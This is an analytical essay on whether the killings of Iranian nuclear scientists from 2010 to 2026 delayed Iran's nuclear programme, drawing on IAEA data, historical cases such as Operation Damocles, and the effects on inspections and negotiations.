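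Suppose enrichment takes 24 months and warhead design, done at the same time, takes 12. The bomb will take 24 months. If somebody kills the design lead and the team loses 9 months before a successor can take over, design will take 21 months. That is still less than 24, so the killing does not delay the bomb.

Suppose instead that enrichment takes only 3 months. The bomb would then have taken 12 months, because design takes longer than enrichment. The same killing extends design to 21 months, so the bomb is delayed by the full 9 months.

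If enrichment takes *E* months, design takes *D* and the killing costs the designers *L*, then:

delay = max(*E*, *D* + *L*) − max(*E*, *D*)

When enrichment takes longer than design, the designers have *E* − *D* months to spare, and a killing delays the bomb only if it sets them back by more than that. If enrichment took 18 months in the example, the designers would have 6 months to spare and the killing would delay the bomb by 3 months.

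How much an attacker gains by killing a weapon designer therefore depends on how much enriched uranium the country already has. Carnegie Endowment (2014) wrote that getting enough weapons-grade material is generally the limiting step, but that for Iran this might by then take only weeks. Garner estimates that turning the material into a weapon would take about a year. If both are roughly right, design had become the slower task by 2014. Killing a designer in 2006, when Iran had hardly begun to enrich, might not have delayed a bomb at all. By 2020, it could have delayed a bomb by almost as long as it set back the design team.

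All this assumes that Iran was trying to build a bomb as fast as it could. According to CSIS, US officials maintained that Iran had not resumed work on a weapon since 2003, although the IAEA found signs of some activity up to 2009. If the officials were right, Iran had no active warhead project in 2010 for the killings to delay, and it had years to train replacements. The killings would then delay a bomb only if Iran later decided to build one before it had replaced the dead scientists.

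### Iran's enrichment before and after the killings

The only detailed public measurements of Iran's progress come from the IAEA, whose inspectors counted centrifuges and weighed uranium throughout these years. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US policy towards Iran, compared the agency's reports from before and after the killings. The table gives the total uranium that Iran had enriched up to 5% by each date, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges.

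| IAEA report | Uranium enriched up to 5%, total so far | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | practically none | no significant number |
| November 2009 | 1,763 kg | 3,936 in use and 4,756 being installed |
| May 2015 | 15,968.5 kg | more than 19,000 |

The agency's reports from the years in between show no collapse. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, the IAEA put the total at about 5,450 kilograms. Average output was therefore about 50 kilograms a month in the three years before the killings, more than 130 a month during them, and more than 260 a month from then until May 2015. Iran also started enriching to nearly 20% in February 2010, a few weeks after Alimohammadi died, and had made 447.8 kilograms of this material by May 2015. While outsiders were arguing about how fast Iran was moving, The New York Review of Books said there was no doubt that enrichment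 was expanding.

Responsible Statecraft concludes that the killings made little if any dent in Iran's progress. That is a fair conclusion about enrichment, but Ahmadi Roshan is the only one of the five men known to have worked at an enrichment plant. Alimohammadi and Shahriari, if they worked on a weapon, worked on neutrons, and the allegation against Rezaeinejad concerned detonator switches. The enrichment figures give little sign that fear and extra security slowed the nuclear establishment as a whole. They cannot show whether Iran lost time on a warhead, because a programme can lose its best warhead designer and still enrich as much uranium.

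Other things affected enrichment in the same years. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of those Iran was running or installing in November 2009. Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes* estimates that the virus slowed the programme by only about a year. The virus also showed Iran's leaders that foreign agencies had penetrated deep into the programme and recruited some of its workers. They would have tightened security after that even if nobody had been killed. Sanctions also made parts harder to buy.

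Diplomacy then reduced Iran's uranium stockpile and installed centrifuges far more than any attack had. Under the JCPOA, Iran shipped 97% of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and put more than 13,000 centrifuges into storage.

The enrichment figures after Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020 are even harder to interpret. Iran resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60%, its highest level yet, in April. By that November it had about 18 kilograms at 60%. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that shortly after the killing Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment. Iran already knew how to enrich to 20%, so the rise mainly reflects a political decision. It is weak evidence about SPND, because Fakhrizadeh worked on weapons rather than enrichment. There was also more sabotage at Natanz around this time. Israel Hayom's *Ex-Mossad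 chief hints Israel behind attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities* (2021) reports that an explosion tore apart the assembly hall for advanced centrifuges in July 2020 and that another damaged an underground enrichment hall in April 2021.

Stuxnet, sanctions and the explosions slowed enrichment, so ignoring them would overstate the effect of the killings. Iran's decisions to expand enrichment would hide any delay the killings caused. But output kept growing through the years when the killings were most frequent, which rules out a large and lasting effect on enrichment.

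### Did scientists leave the work?

The number of scientists who resigned, or of graduates who chose another field, would be a better measure of fear than kilograms of uranium, but no reliable count is public. Yossi Cohen, the former Mossad chief, said in a 2021 television interview that some Iranian scientists had given up their work after Israel warned them, even indirectly. He gave no number, at least in the account that Israel Hayom published with the Associated Press. He was also addressing the scientists who remained, so he had good reason to suggest that others were leaving. His claim is plausible, since the killings probably frightened some scientists, but the only evidence for it is his own account of his agency's success.

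Golden's *How the CIA Staged Sham Academic Conferences to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program* describes Brain Drain, a CIA programme begun under President George W. Bush to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. Because the agency could hardly approach scientists inside Iran, it secretly paid for academic conferences abroad and approached them there. It offered to resettle defectors with their wives and children and pay for the children's education. A former intelligence officer told Golden that enough scientists defected, through conferences and by other routes, to hinder Iran's weapons programme. One engineer who had assembled centrifuges agreed to defect if he could study for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two academics confirmed important parts of that story, though the head of the department said he knew nothing about it.

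The killings seem to have made the CIA's offers to defect more persuasive. Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer who tried to recruit Iranian nuclear scientists, told The New Yorker that three-quarters of those he approached had agreed to cooperate. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* recounts that the magazine's reporter attributed this to an "existential offer: defect or die". The reporter corroborated the essentials of Chalker's story but caught him exaggerating, and Chalker said he was talking to repair his reputation.

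Chalker is also confident that the scientists who turned him down were killed. If a quarter of those he approached refused, and all who refused were killed, the five or six known deaths would mean he approached no more than two dozen people. Fear of assassination cannot explain all the defections, because the CIA was already recruiting before Iranian scientists had much reason to fear being killed. The Los Angeles Times reported on Brain Drain in 2007, when only the disputed death of Ardeshir Hosseinpour had occurred.

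Tobey argues that an attacker can at most hope to delay a weapons programme, though he does not deny that killings can frighten people away. He finds it hard to imagine a country with enough scientists to support such a programme but too few to withstand the loss of several. He adds that if diplomacy has failed, even a delay can count as a victory. Cohen's claim is compatible with this, since a programme that can withstand several deaths can also withstand several resignations. Tobey would be wrong only if fear drove everyone out of a whole speciality, and Cohen did not claim that it had. Tobey's argument is weaker on the length of the delay. It does not establish whether a programme would need two months or two years to recover, and the difference could matter to a government that hopes to negotiate or prepare an attack in the meantime.

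### Nearly 100 cases since 1944

One country's history cannot show what would have happened if nobody had killed its scientists, but comparing many countries might. Jordan and Whitlark's dataset on scientist targeting is the most ambitious attempt so far. In their Georgia Tech article, they report that at least four states have targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union have also carried out some. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

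Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing individual experts may delay a country's progress towards nuclear weapons, but that targeting alone is unlikely to destroy a programme and could make the country want the weapons more. The public may see the dead as martyrs and rally behind the government, which can then redouble its efforts. Jordan and Whitlark also note that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran.

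Their conclusion agrees with Tobey's, but it is too early to treat it as statistical confirmation. The article summarises their findings without estimating how long the delays last, and Jordan's CV at Georgia Tech lists their paper, "Targeting the Talent", as work in progress. The dataset also mixes killings with threats and abductions, which work in different ways. For example, when the Allies and the Soviet Union raced to capture German scientists at the end of the Second World War, they also wanted those scientists for their own bomb programmes. A government could not reliably predict the effect of a killing from an average over all these cases.

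The 100 cases also come from only nine programmes, so there are only nine outcomes to compare when judging whether a country got the bomb, or got it late. States presumably attack the programmes that worry them most, which tend to be the most advanced or the most determined. These programmes might therefore get further than others even if the attacks slowed them down. States also rarely rely on attacking scientists alone. A year after the murder of Iraq's nuclear chief in Paris, the Israeli air force destroyed Iraq's reactor, so nobody can say how much the murder alone would have delayed Iraq. A scientist who quietly resigns after a threatening phone call may never appear in any dataset, so the cases in which intimidation worked best could be missing.

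### The German rocket engineers in Egypt

The campaign that came closest to success was Operation Damocles, which Israel ran in the 1960s against the German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt. Several of them had been important in Germany's wartime rocket programme and later worked at a research institute in Stuttgart. They felt underemployed there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, and in 1959 they approached the Egyptian government.

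Mossad responded in 1962 by killing Heinz Krug, who ran a company that bought equipment for the rockets, and later tried to kill Hans Kleinwachter, an electronics expert. In 1963 the Swiss authorities arrested two Mossad agents for threatening the daughter of Paul Goercke, the project's manager. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* says the scandal endangered Israel's efforts to improve relations with West Germany, and Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, halted the operation.

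Israel had also been appealing to the West German government, according to *Operation Damocles*, a Publishers Weekly review of a history of the campaign. In Bergman's account, quoted by Jewish Virtual Library, these appeals ended the project. West Germany offered the scientists jobs at home, nearly all accepted, "perhaps in fear for their lives", and Egypt gave up.

Reports from the time give a less clear picture. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reported that Germans in Cairo denied that better-paid jobs had lured anyone away. They said that about 30 lower-ranking aircraft workers had left, but only because their contracts had ended, and that two Germans were applying for every vacancy. These men worked for Egypt and were unlikely to admit it if the project was collapsing. Still, if 500 were still at work, the threats had not driven the Germans out.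 The job offers may also have come after this report.

Historians have not settled how much the threats contributed to the engineers' departure from Egypt. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle* (2016), an article on the Austrians who worked for Egypt, calls the German contribution only partly researched. It dates the arms programme from 1958 to 1969, so some of the work outlasted Operation Damocles by years. It also describes West German policy as passive and reserved, which suggests that Bonn was reluctant to act. The engineers received both threats and offers within a few years, so nobody can tell how many would have left for the money alone.

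Even so, foreign employees would probably be easier to persuade to leave than nationals. The Germans had gone to Egypt for interesting work, and a good job in Germany offered that without the danger. They could go home legally and take their families with them. Their government wanted good relations with the country threatening them, or at least had reasons to avoid a scandal. Egypt had hired them because it lacked such experts, so it would have struggled to replace them with Egyptians, although it could apparently recruit more Germans.

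An Iranian scientist who wants to leave is in a much worse position, because his government will regard him as a traitor if he accepts a job from the country threatening him. Alhurra's *How Mossad's 'Foreign Legion' Breached Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that after the war of June 2025, Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, on charges of passing Israel information that helped it kill a colleague. State television broadcast his confession, which deserves the same suspicion as the earlier ones. Whether or not he was guilty, every other scientist could see the penalty. Many Iranian scientists may also believe in their work, and a colleague's murder could strengthen that belief.

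*Brain Drain* shows that scientists can still be persuaded to leave their own country, but that doing so is expensive. The CIA spent between $500,000 and $2 million on each conference in the hope of getting a few minutes alone with one scientist, whereas West Germany only had to offer its citizens work.

Agahi describes a third approach, which the United States and its partners used after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The collapse left behind thousands of weapons scientists, and the United States feared that poverty would drive some of them to sell their skills to other countries. It and its partners funded civilian research for them to do instead, partly through an international centre founded in 1992. Most of the scientists were nationals of the countries where they worked, and nobody had to threaten them or smuggle them out. The programme could operate openly because their governments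 agreed to it. Iran's government has never agreed to such a programme, so Israel and the CIA had to make their offers in secret, to people who risked execution if they accepted.

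## Does killing many scientists at once, and openly, work better?

The campaign of 2010 to 2020 killed five men, and Israel did not acknowledge it. In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 scientists in twelve days, and its army published names. If the earlier killings achieved little because they were few and secret, the 2025 killings should have achieved more.

### Who died in June 2025

On 14 June, the second day of the war, the Israeli army (IDF, 2025) announced that it had killed nine senior scientists, whom it called "significant knowledge centers" in Iran's nuclear project. It later added two more to its list. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, put the total at 14 or more, according to GDN Online. A study that July by the Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 dead, including the army's eleven and eight others reported by Iranian media.

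Not all of the nineteen were weapons scientists. The institute found little public information about eight of them and no link between any of the eight and the Amad Plan or SPND. One was an antenna specialist, and another was the wife of a man on the army's list; he was apparently the target. An AI specialist may have died only because a building across the street exploded. Ali Bekai Karimi, also among the eight, has a name so close to that of Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, on the army's list, that they could be the same man.

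Much more is known about the eleven. Their average age was 60. All had worked at or with SPND, six as senior managers, and nine had been in the Amad Plan. Ten also held university posts, five at Shahid Beheshti University, where Majid Shahriari had taught until his murder in 2010. The institute lists their skills, and several had more than one.

| Skill | Men | Use in a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
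| Explosives and ways of setting them off | 6 | compressing the uranium core |
| Neutron initiators | 4 | starting the chain reaction at the right instant |
| Diagnostics | 4 | measuring whether a test of a component worked |
| Nuclear codes and simulation | at least 3 | predicting how a weapon would behave |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 | delivery |
| Foreign procurement | 2 | getting equipment despite sanctions |
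| Theory of gas centrifuges | 2 | enrichment |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 | none directly |

The evidence for these men's weapons work varies. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi ran the Amad Plan's diagnostics, and an image in the archive that Mossad stole in 2018 shows him at a test. The United States sanctioned five of the eleven in 2019 and a sixth, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, a month before the war. For four others, the institute relies heavily on the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran and cites unnamed government sources.

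Israel killed many of the scientists at home, so relatives and neighbours died with them. Mostafa Sadati-Armaki, one of the institute's eight, died with his wife, their three children and his in-laws, according to an Iranian news agency quoted in Global Village Space's *Iranian nuclear scientist and his family killed in Israeli attack*.

Accounts differ on how many people died in the strike that killed Seddighi Saber hours before the ceasefire. Dawn reports that Iranian state television said 11 members of his family died. Haaretz (2025) quotes a local official who counted nine dead and 33 injured, while Ynet's *‘Iran’s atomic bomb hope’* mentions 15 deaths besides his own. The institute treats the danger to families as part of the message other scientists would take from the attacks.

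### What Israel did differently

The attackers of 2010 to 2020 could not announce what their victims had done wrong. But during the 2025 war, the institute reports, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Israel also offered rewards and safety to Iranians who informed on secret nuclear work, so anyone who joined a secret project would now have to wonder which colleagues might report it.

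Israel also attacked documents and laboratories. A dead scientist's successor can learn from surviving colleagues, from written records or by repeating the experiments, and the earlier killings had left most of these options open. This time Israel destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive, apparently in the basement of SPND's headquarters, and wrecked sites where Iran developed and made weapon components. Nobody outside Iran knows how many other copies exist. The Amad Plan's leaders had insisted on thorough records, so SPND may well have kept more than one set.

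A death threat changes a scientist's behaviour only if he believes obeying it will save him. Israel's rule was clear enough, but how it chose its victims was less clear. The best public evidence against several of the eleven concerned work from two decades earlier. A physicist who had worked on the Amad Plan as a young man and had taught ever since could not be sure he was safe, and might decide quitting would gain him nothing.

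Al Majalla reports that Iran moved surviving scientists and their families into secure housing and replaced the scientists who taught at universities. This protects them but deprives students of their most experienced teachers.

### Could Iran replace them?

Zarka, speaking for the government that had ordered the killings, said that losing "the whole group" had set the programme back "by quite a number of years". He thought it would now be almost impossible for Iran to build a weapon from whatever equipment and material had survived.

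The institute, which is more independent, also thinks Iran will find it much harder to recover than before. It describes the earlier killings as isolated attacks whose effects Iran could manage in the long term. This time Israel killed many of the programme's most senior people at once, and a programme this afraid of leaks had probably let only a few people know how its latest components were meant to work together. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* likewise argues that killing people with tacit knowledge can do as much damage as destroying buildings.

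Killing ten scientists in one night might do more than ten times the damage of killing one, because it also removes people who could train their successors. Suppose five people in a country can do a certain calculation. If one dies, the other four can train a successor, but if three die together, the remaining two have to do all the work and all the teaching. Something like this may have happened to the Iranians who could calculate a bomb's yield (the size of its explosion). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies describes three of the dead, Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi, as among the few Iranian experts in this. Tobey's argument that a programme can withstand several deaths is weakest for a speciality this small.

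Iranian officials insisted that they could fill the gaps, and one told the Tasnim news agency that "hundreds of nuclear scientists" could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the dead were "key players" and that closing the gap would take time, but said that others could take their places. His account of the loss is more credible than Zarka's because he had less reason to exaggerate it.

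Outside analysts also expected Iran to find replacements. The Cipher Brief predicted during the war that the killings would have limited impact because the dead belonged to a deep workforce with divided tasks. But its examples include teams that make centrifuge rotors, who cannot replace a designer of neutron initiators. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* says Iran could replace its top scientists over time, but that fear could keep the survivors from working openly. It also says Israel's evident infiltration of the Iranian state would make it harder to recruit for a secret project.

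The victims had prepared to be replaced. According to the institute, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani and other veterans of the Amad Plan built up university teaching partly to create a pool of recruits for secret work. Their average age was 60, so many would have retired within about ten years anyway. Israel deprived Iran of their last working years, when they would have passed on whatever they had not yet taught.

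Iran could also choose a weapon that needs less of the lost expertise. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, so it does not need the precisely timed explosives in which most of the eleven specialised. Dino Garner, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues that the killings will hold Iran back for years, but concedes that they affect this route least. Such a bomb would be crude, and Iran would have to deliver it by ship or truck. The killings may therefore have done more to keep Iran from a missile warhead than from a first bomb.

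### The war of 2026

The threats may not have deterred all the surviving scientists. On 3 March 2026, days into the next war, Israel bombed a site called Min Zadai on the edge of Tehran. According to The Jerusalem Post, an army spokesman said that Israeli intelligence had found the site by following nuclear scientists who tried to travel there secretly. If so, some of the survivors had gone back to weapons work within nine months of Israel's threat to kill them.

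Israel had a reason to say this, because its government had claimed in 2025 to have wiped out the programme and now needed to justify another war. *The Jerusalem Post* noted that even the institute at first raised doubts about the site. Later evidence made the claim more plausible. The institute's later review treated Min Zadai as a suspected weapons site, and the French newspaper *Le Monde* linked it to work on the metal cores of bombs, according to *The Jerusalem Post*.

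Israel killed more scientists during this war and again acknowledged it publicly. The IDF (2026) announced that its opening attack on 28 February killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, and his predecessor, Reza Mozaffari-Nia. DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Netanyahu claimed the killing of a senior nuclear scientist on 12 March and of two more later that month, adding that "the hand is still outstretched". An airstrike on 28 March killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family. Iranian media called him "an ordinary citizen", according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026).

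Not all the dead were senior. Salem and Shalev, in *Before winding down the war*, looked into Mohammad Reza Kia, who was buried as a martyr in his home town in late March, and found a few research papers, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study in nuclear engineering. An Israeli security source told them that Israel was targeting scientists, archives and laboratories, "and also the ranks that could replace them". This suggests that Iran could still replace the scientists killed in 2025.

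There is no reliable total for 2026. Garner writes of "dozens" killed across both wars.

Unlike the year before, Israel and the United States did little new damage to the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins, and concentrated on places where Iran might design and build a weapon. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarises an institute report from May that counted between nine and 12 such sites, including university buildings. In June, officials at Shahid Beheshti University told Press TV that research was continuing at its laser institute despite extensive damage (*Shahid Beheshti University’s laser institute continues scientific work despite US-Israeli strike*, 2026), but Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which wants to look resilient.

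A truce on 7 April paused the war, and in mid-June the United States and Iran announced a deal to halt it, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

### How much longer would a bomb take?

The most useful estimates come from US intelligence, as described by anonymous sources in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report of 4 May 2026 carried by Mahoning Matters. Before June 2025, US agencies thought Iran could make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months. After the 12-day war, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. It was unchanged two months into the 2026 war.

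On these figures, the killings and the bombing of 2025 together set Iran back about six months, so the killings alone set it back no more than that. The loss of three enrichment plants could explain most or all of the delay. The estimate conflicts with Zarka's claim that Iran was set back many years.

The 2026 war comes closer to isolating the effect of the killings, since it mostly spared enrichment facilities while Israel killed the head of SPND, its research chief and others. The American estimate did not change. But this is weak evidence about the killings alone, because Israel also bombed laboratories, and the sources attribute the unchanged estimate partly to the American focus on conventional military targets.

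A setback in weapon design delays the bomb only if design is slower than enrichment, as the worked example showed, and informed people disagree about which is slower now. In May the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that Iran was a few weeks from weapons-grade uranium but would then need months to make a weapon, according to a news summary by the Carnegie Endowment. If he was right, design is the slower task, and serious damage to design should have lengthened the estimate. Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) reports that David Albright, who heads the institute, said in June that "the centrifuge program as it was no longer exists". If that means enrichment is now the slower task, the killings could have done great damage to weapon design without delaying the bomb.

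The institute's May 2026 report disputes the American estimate. It rates Iran's chances of completing a weapon as low, even over one to two years, because the attacks destroyed equipment and killed people needed for the last stages. The institute relied largely on satellite images, which show damage to buildings far better than they show the loss of expertise.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how soon Iran could build a bomb and the other whether it would work. Albright told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. That is the most plausible effect of losing so many specialists in testing and simulation. Their successors might still assemble a weapon within a year, but they would have less reason to trust it, and a government may hesitate to rely for its survival on a bomb its own scientists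 doubt.

Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, also expects the dead scientists' experience to be hard to replace and their successors to be afraid. But he told Fox News that the full impact on Iran's weapons work is still unclear, because it is easier to count deaths and damaged sites than to judge what Iran can still do.

### The programme at the end of 2026

Iran probably still has its most valuable nuclear asset, its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. The figure of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, the day the first war began. Inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Murphy reports that the stockpile was still unaccounted for as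 of 19 November.

The institute's best guess is that between 265 and 287 kilograms lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Iran's foreign minister says that the material is under rubble and that Iran has no plans to recover it. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

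In May the institute saw no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment. But Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the war began on the day inspectors were due to visit. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

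Former Israeli officials also doubt that the threat has gone. At a conference in July 2026, Avner Vilan, a former senior security official, said that Iran still had the expertise to continue, along with uranium and some centrifuges. Sima Shine, a former head of Mossad's research division, said that the dominant voices in Iran now call nuclear weapons necessary, though she was not certain that Iran would build them. Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026) reports both remarks. Two wars and the death of Ali Khamenei, who had said that Islam forbade the bomb, would be enough to explain the shift in opinion that Shine described, so nobody can say how much the killing of scientists added to it.

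### Could the survivors sell what they know?

Scientists who are afraid to work for Iran may still take their knowledge elsewhere. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control treaties, warns that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise to other states or to armed groups that want nuclear weapons. A state would be the more dangerous buyer because, as Davenport points out, armed groups would struggle to get enriched uranium and are unlikely to have the means to enrich it further or turn it into metal for a bomb.

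Iran has itself benefited from this trade. According to the institute's study, a former Soviet weapons expert came to Iran in 1996, only a few years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and lived there until 2002. He helped the Amad Plan with its explosives work and, around 2000, trained Saeed Borji, one of the eleven whom Israel killed in 2025.

Davenport worries most about a similar collapse in Iran, or serious internal unrest. For now, the government keeps its surviving scientists under guard and executes people it accuses of spying, so few could get out of the country. If the government fell, the guards might leave while the scientists still feared for their lives, and a foreign state that offered them safety as well as money would have a good chance of hiring them.

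Garner wants the United States to make the first offer and encourage the surviving scientists to defect. His model is the programmes that found civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists, and he thinks men in hiding would be unusually willing to listen. They would first have to believe that an offer from Israel's closest ally was genuine, and that the people who had threatened to kill them would now leave them alone.

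## What did the killings do to inspections and negotiations?

The secure housing that protects Iran's surviving nuclear scientists also makes it harder for IAEA inspectors to meet them, and inspectors need to talk to scientists as well as measure uranium.

### Why inspectors need people

An inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium and compare the result with what Iran declared. Work on a weapon's design is much harder to check because most of it uses no nuclear material. Researchers can simulate an explosion on a computer and run many tests of a bomb's explosives without enriched uranium. Inspectors have to look for such work in purchases, documents and people's accounts of their work.

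Tobey argues that the IAEA cannot do its job properly unless it knows who matters in a programme and what each person does. He compares verification to making a mosaic, and writes that without access to individuals, inspectors "would not have half the tiles they need".

Inspectors use interviews to check people's accounts against each other and against written records. If a physics department has bought an unusual neutron detector, inspectors can ask the professor who ordered it what he used it for, ask his technician separately, and compare both answers with the department's publications. Only a dishonest department has to prepare for this by teaching everybody the same story. The managers of the Amad Plan prepared for such questions in 2003, when they sorted their research by whether they could explain it as something else.

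The IAEA cannot force anyone to talk. In 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq unusually strong powers to interview people without an Iraqi official present and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. The council assumed that a scientist who talked had most to fear from his own government. After 2010 an Iranian scientist also had to fear a foreign government, which might learn from an interview how important he was.

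Tobey warns that killings give a state a reason, or a pretext, to refuse interviews, because it can argue that revealing who does what would endanger its scientists. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a government believes this, but it helps to know whether it was already refusing interviews before anyone was killed. When the Security Council sanctioned Fakhrizadeh in March 2007, almost three years before a bomb killed Masoud Alimohammadi, it noted that Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview him about the Physics Research Centre, which he had once headed. The killings did not cause this refusal, though they made it easier to defend. Fakhrizadeh's own death then deprived the agency of its best potential witness to Iran's weapons work.

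### Did the UN or the IAEA expose the scientists?

The Security Council sanctioned Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh on the same day. Israel killed Abbasi-Davani three months before the UN Security Council (2025) re-established its sanctions list on 28 September 2025, but he is still the first person on it. His entry describes him as working closely with Fakhrizadeh, who had been dead for almost five years when the list was re-established.

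Iranian officials have blamed the IAEA for such exposure since the first year of the killings. Three days after the bombings of November 2010, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that experts who had cooperated with the IAEA later found their names on UN sanctions lists and now feared for their lives. "Of course the agency is responsible also," he added, according to Trend (2010), an Azerbaijani news agency.

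A year later he wrote to Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, that the agency had made scientists targets by naming them in its new report on Iran's weapons work, according to Kreider and Momtaz's *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (2011). President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad went further, claiming that Iranian investigations had found the IAEA had given Israel the names, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*.

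In 2011, Abbasi-Davani complained that sanctions papers had contained his murdered colleagues' names and addresses. When he returned to the agency's general conference in 2012, he accused the agency of indifference to the killings and made insinuations about its inspectors, as Sahimi reported in *Atom Chief Slams IAEA, Reports Sabotage; Khamenei* (2012).

Some of this is true. The Security Council did publish the names of Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh, and attackers later targeted both. But Fakhrizadeh was the only one of the five men killed by 2020 who was on the UN list, so the list cannot have exposed the other four. Abbasi-Davani's entry gives no address. Alimohammadi, Shahriari and Rezaeinejad were already dead when the IAEA published its November 2011 report. Fakhrizadeh's entry also contradicts Soltanieh's claim that scientists suffered for cooperating, because it records that Iran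 refused to let him be interviewed.

No public evidence shows that the IAEA passed a scientist's name to Israel. Iranian state media repeated the accusation in June 2025, citing documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed that the documents show this. Israel also had other ways to find these men, since several were professors who published under their own names and Mossad had informers in Iran.

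Even a false accusation can damage inspections, because a scientist who believes it will avoid inspectors. Tobey saw Abbasi-Davani's 2011 speech as an attack on the agency's legitimacy and feared that Iran could use the killings as an excuse to end inspections whenever it found them inconvenient.

### The agreement of 2015

Tobey also predicted in early 2012 that the deaths would probably harden Iran's position in negotiations. Yet after the killing of four scientists, Iran still agreed to an interim nuclear deal in November 2013 and the JCPOA in July 2015. It accepted much closer inspection than before, including a long-term IAEA presence and monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate and the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

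The killings stopped 22 months before the interim agreement, and in between, Hassan Rouhani won the presidency on a promise to get sanctions lifted. The JCPOA therefore shows that Iran could reach an agreement after the killings had stopped, when it had a lot to gain. It is weaker evidence about the effect of killing a scientist during or just before negotiations.

The agreement gave inspectors more access to Iran's uranium than to its weapons scientists. In December 2015 the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work without interviewing Fakhrizadeh.

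Some supporters of covert action argue that it made the JCPOA possible by giving sanctions and diplomacy time to work. If they mean that covert action slowed enrichment, the killings contributed little, because output kept rising and Stuxnet did more measurable damage.

The argument that the killings allowed time for talks is more plausible if they helped persuade other Israeli ministers to put off the air attack that Benjamin Netanyahu and Ehud Barak wanted around 2011. The killings could have had this effect even if they did not slow Iran's nuclear program at all. But American opposition to an attack could explain just as well why Israel held back.

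### The law of December 2020

Fakhrizadeh's death had a more visible political effect. Iran's parliament first tabled a bill to expand the nuclear programme in early November 2020, on the anniversary of the 1979 seizure of the US embassy, according to Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program*. Deputies gave it "single urgency", meaning they should consider it within two weeks. They still had not passed it when Fakhrizadeh died on 27 November. They then raised it to "double urgency", meaning debate should start almost immediately, and passed it on 1 December.

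The Guardian Council, a panel of 12 jurists and scholars that can veto laws, sent the bill back for one change and approved it the next day. The Iran Times (2020) reported that 251 deputies, about 90%, voted in favour, and inferred that even many reformists had felt obliged to support the bill after the killing.

The law, titled "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", made these main demands, as translated in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*.

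| Subject | What the government had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20% | produce and store at least 120 kg a year | start at once |
| Enriched uranium overall | raise monthly output by at least 500 kg | start at once |
| IR-2M centrifuges | start running at least 1,000 | three months |
| IR-6 centrifuges, a newer model | start with at least 164, then expand to 1,000 | three months, then one year |
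| Uranium metal | open a factory in Isfahan | five months |
| Heavy-water reactors | bring one into operation near Arak and design another | give parliament a timetable within a month |
| Inspections | stop those beyond the basic safeguards agreement, unless other parties to the JCPOA restored Iran's oil sales and banking | two months |

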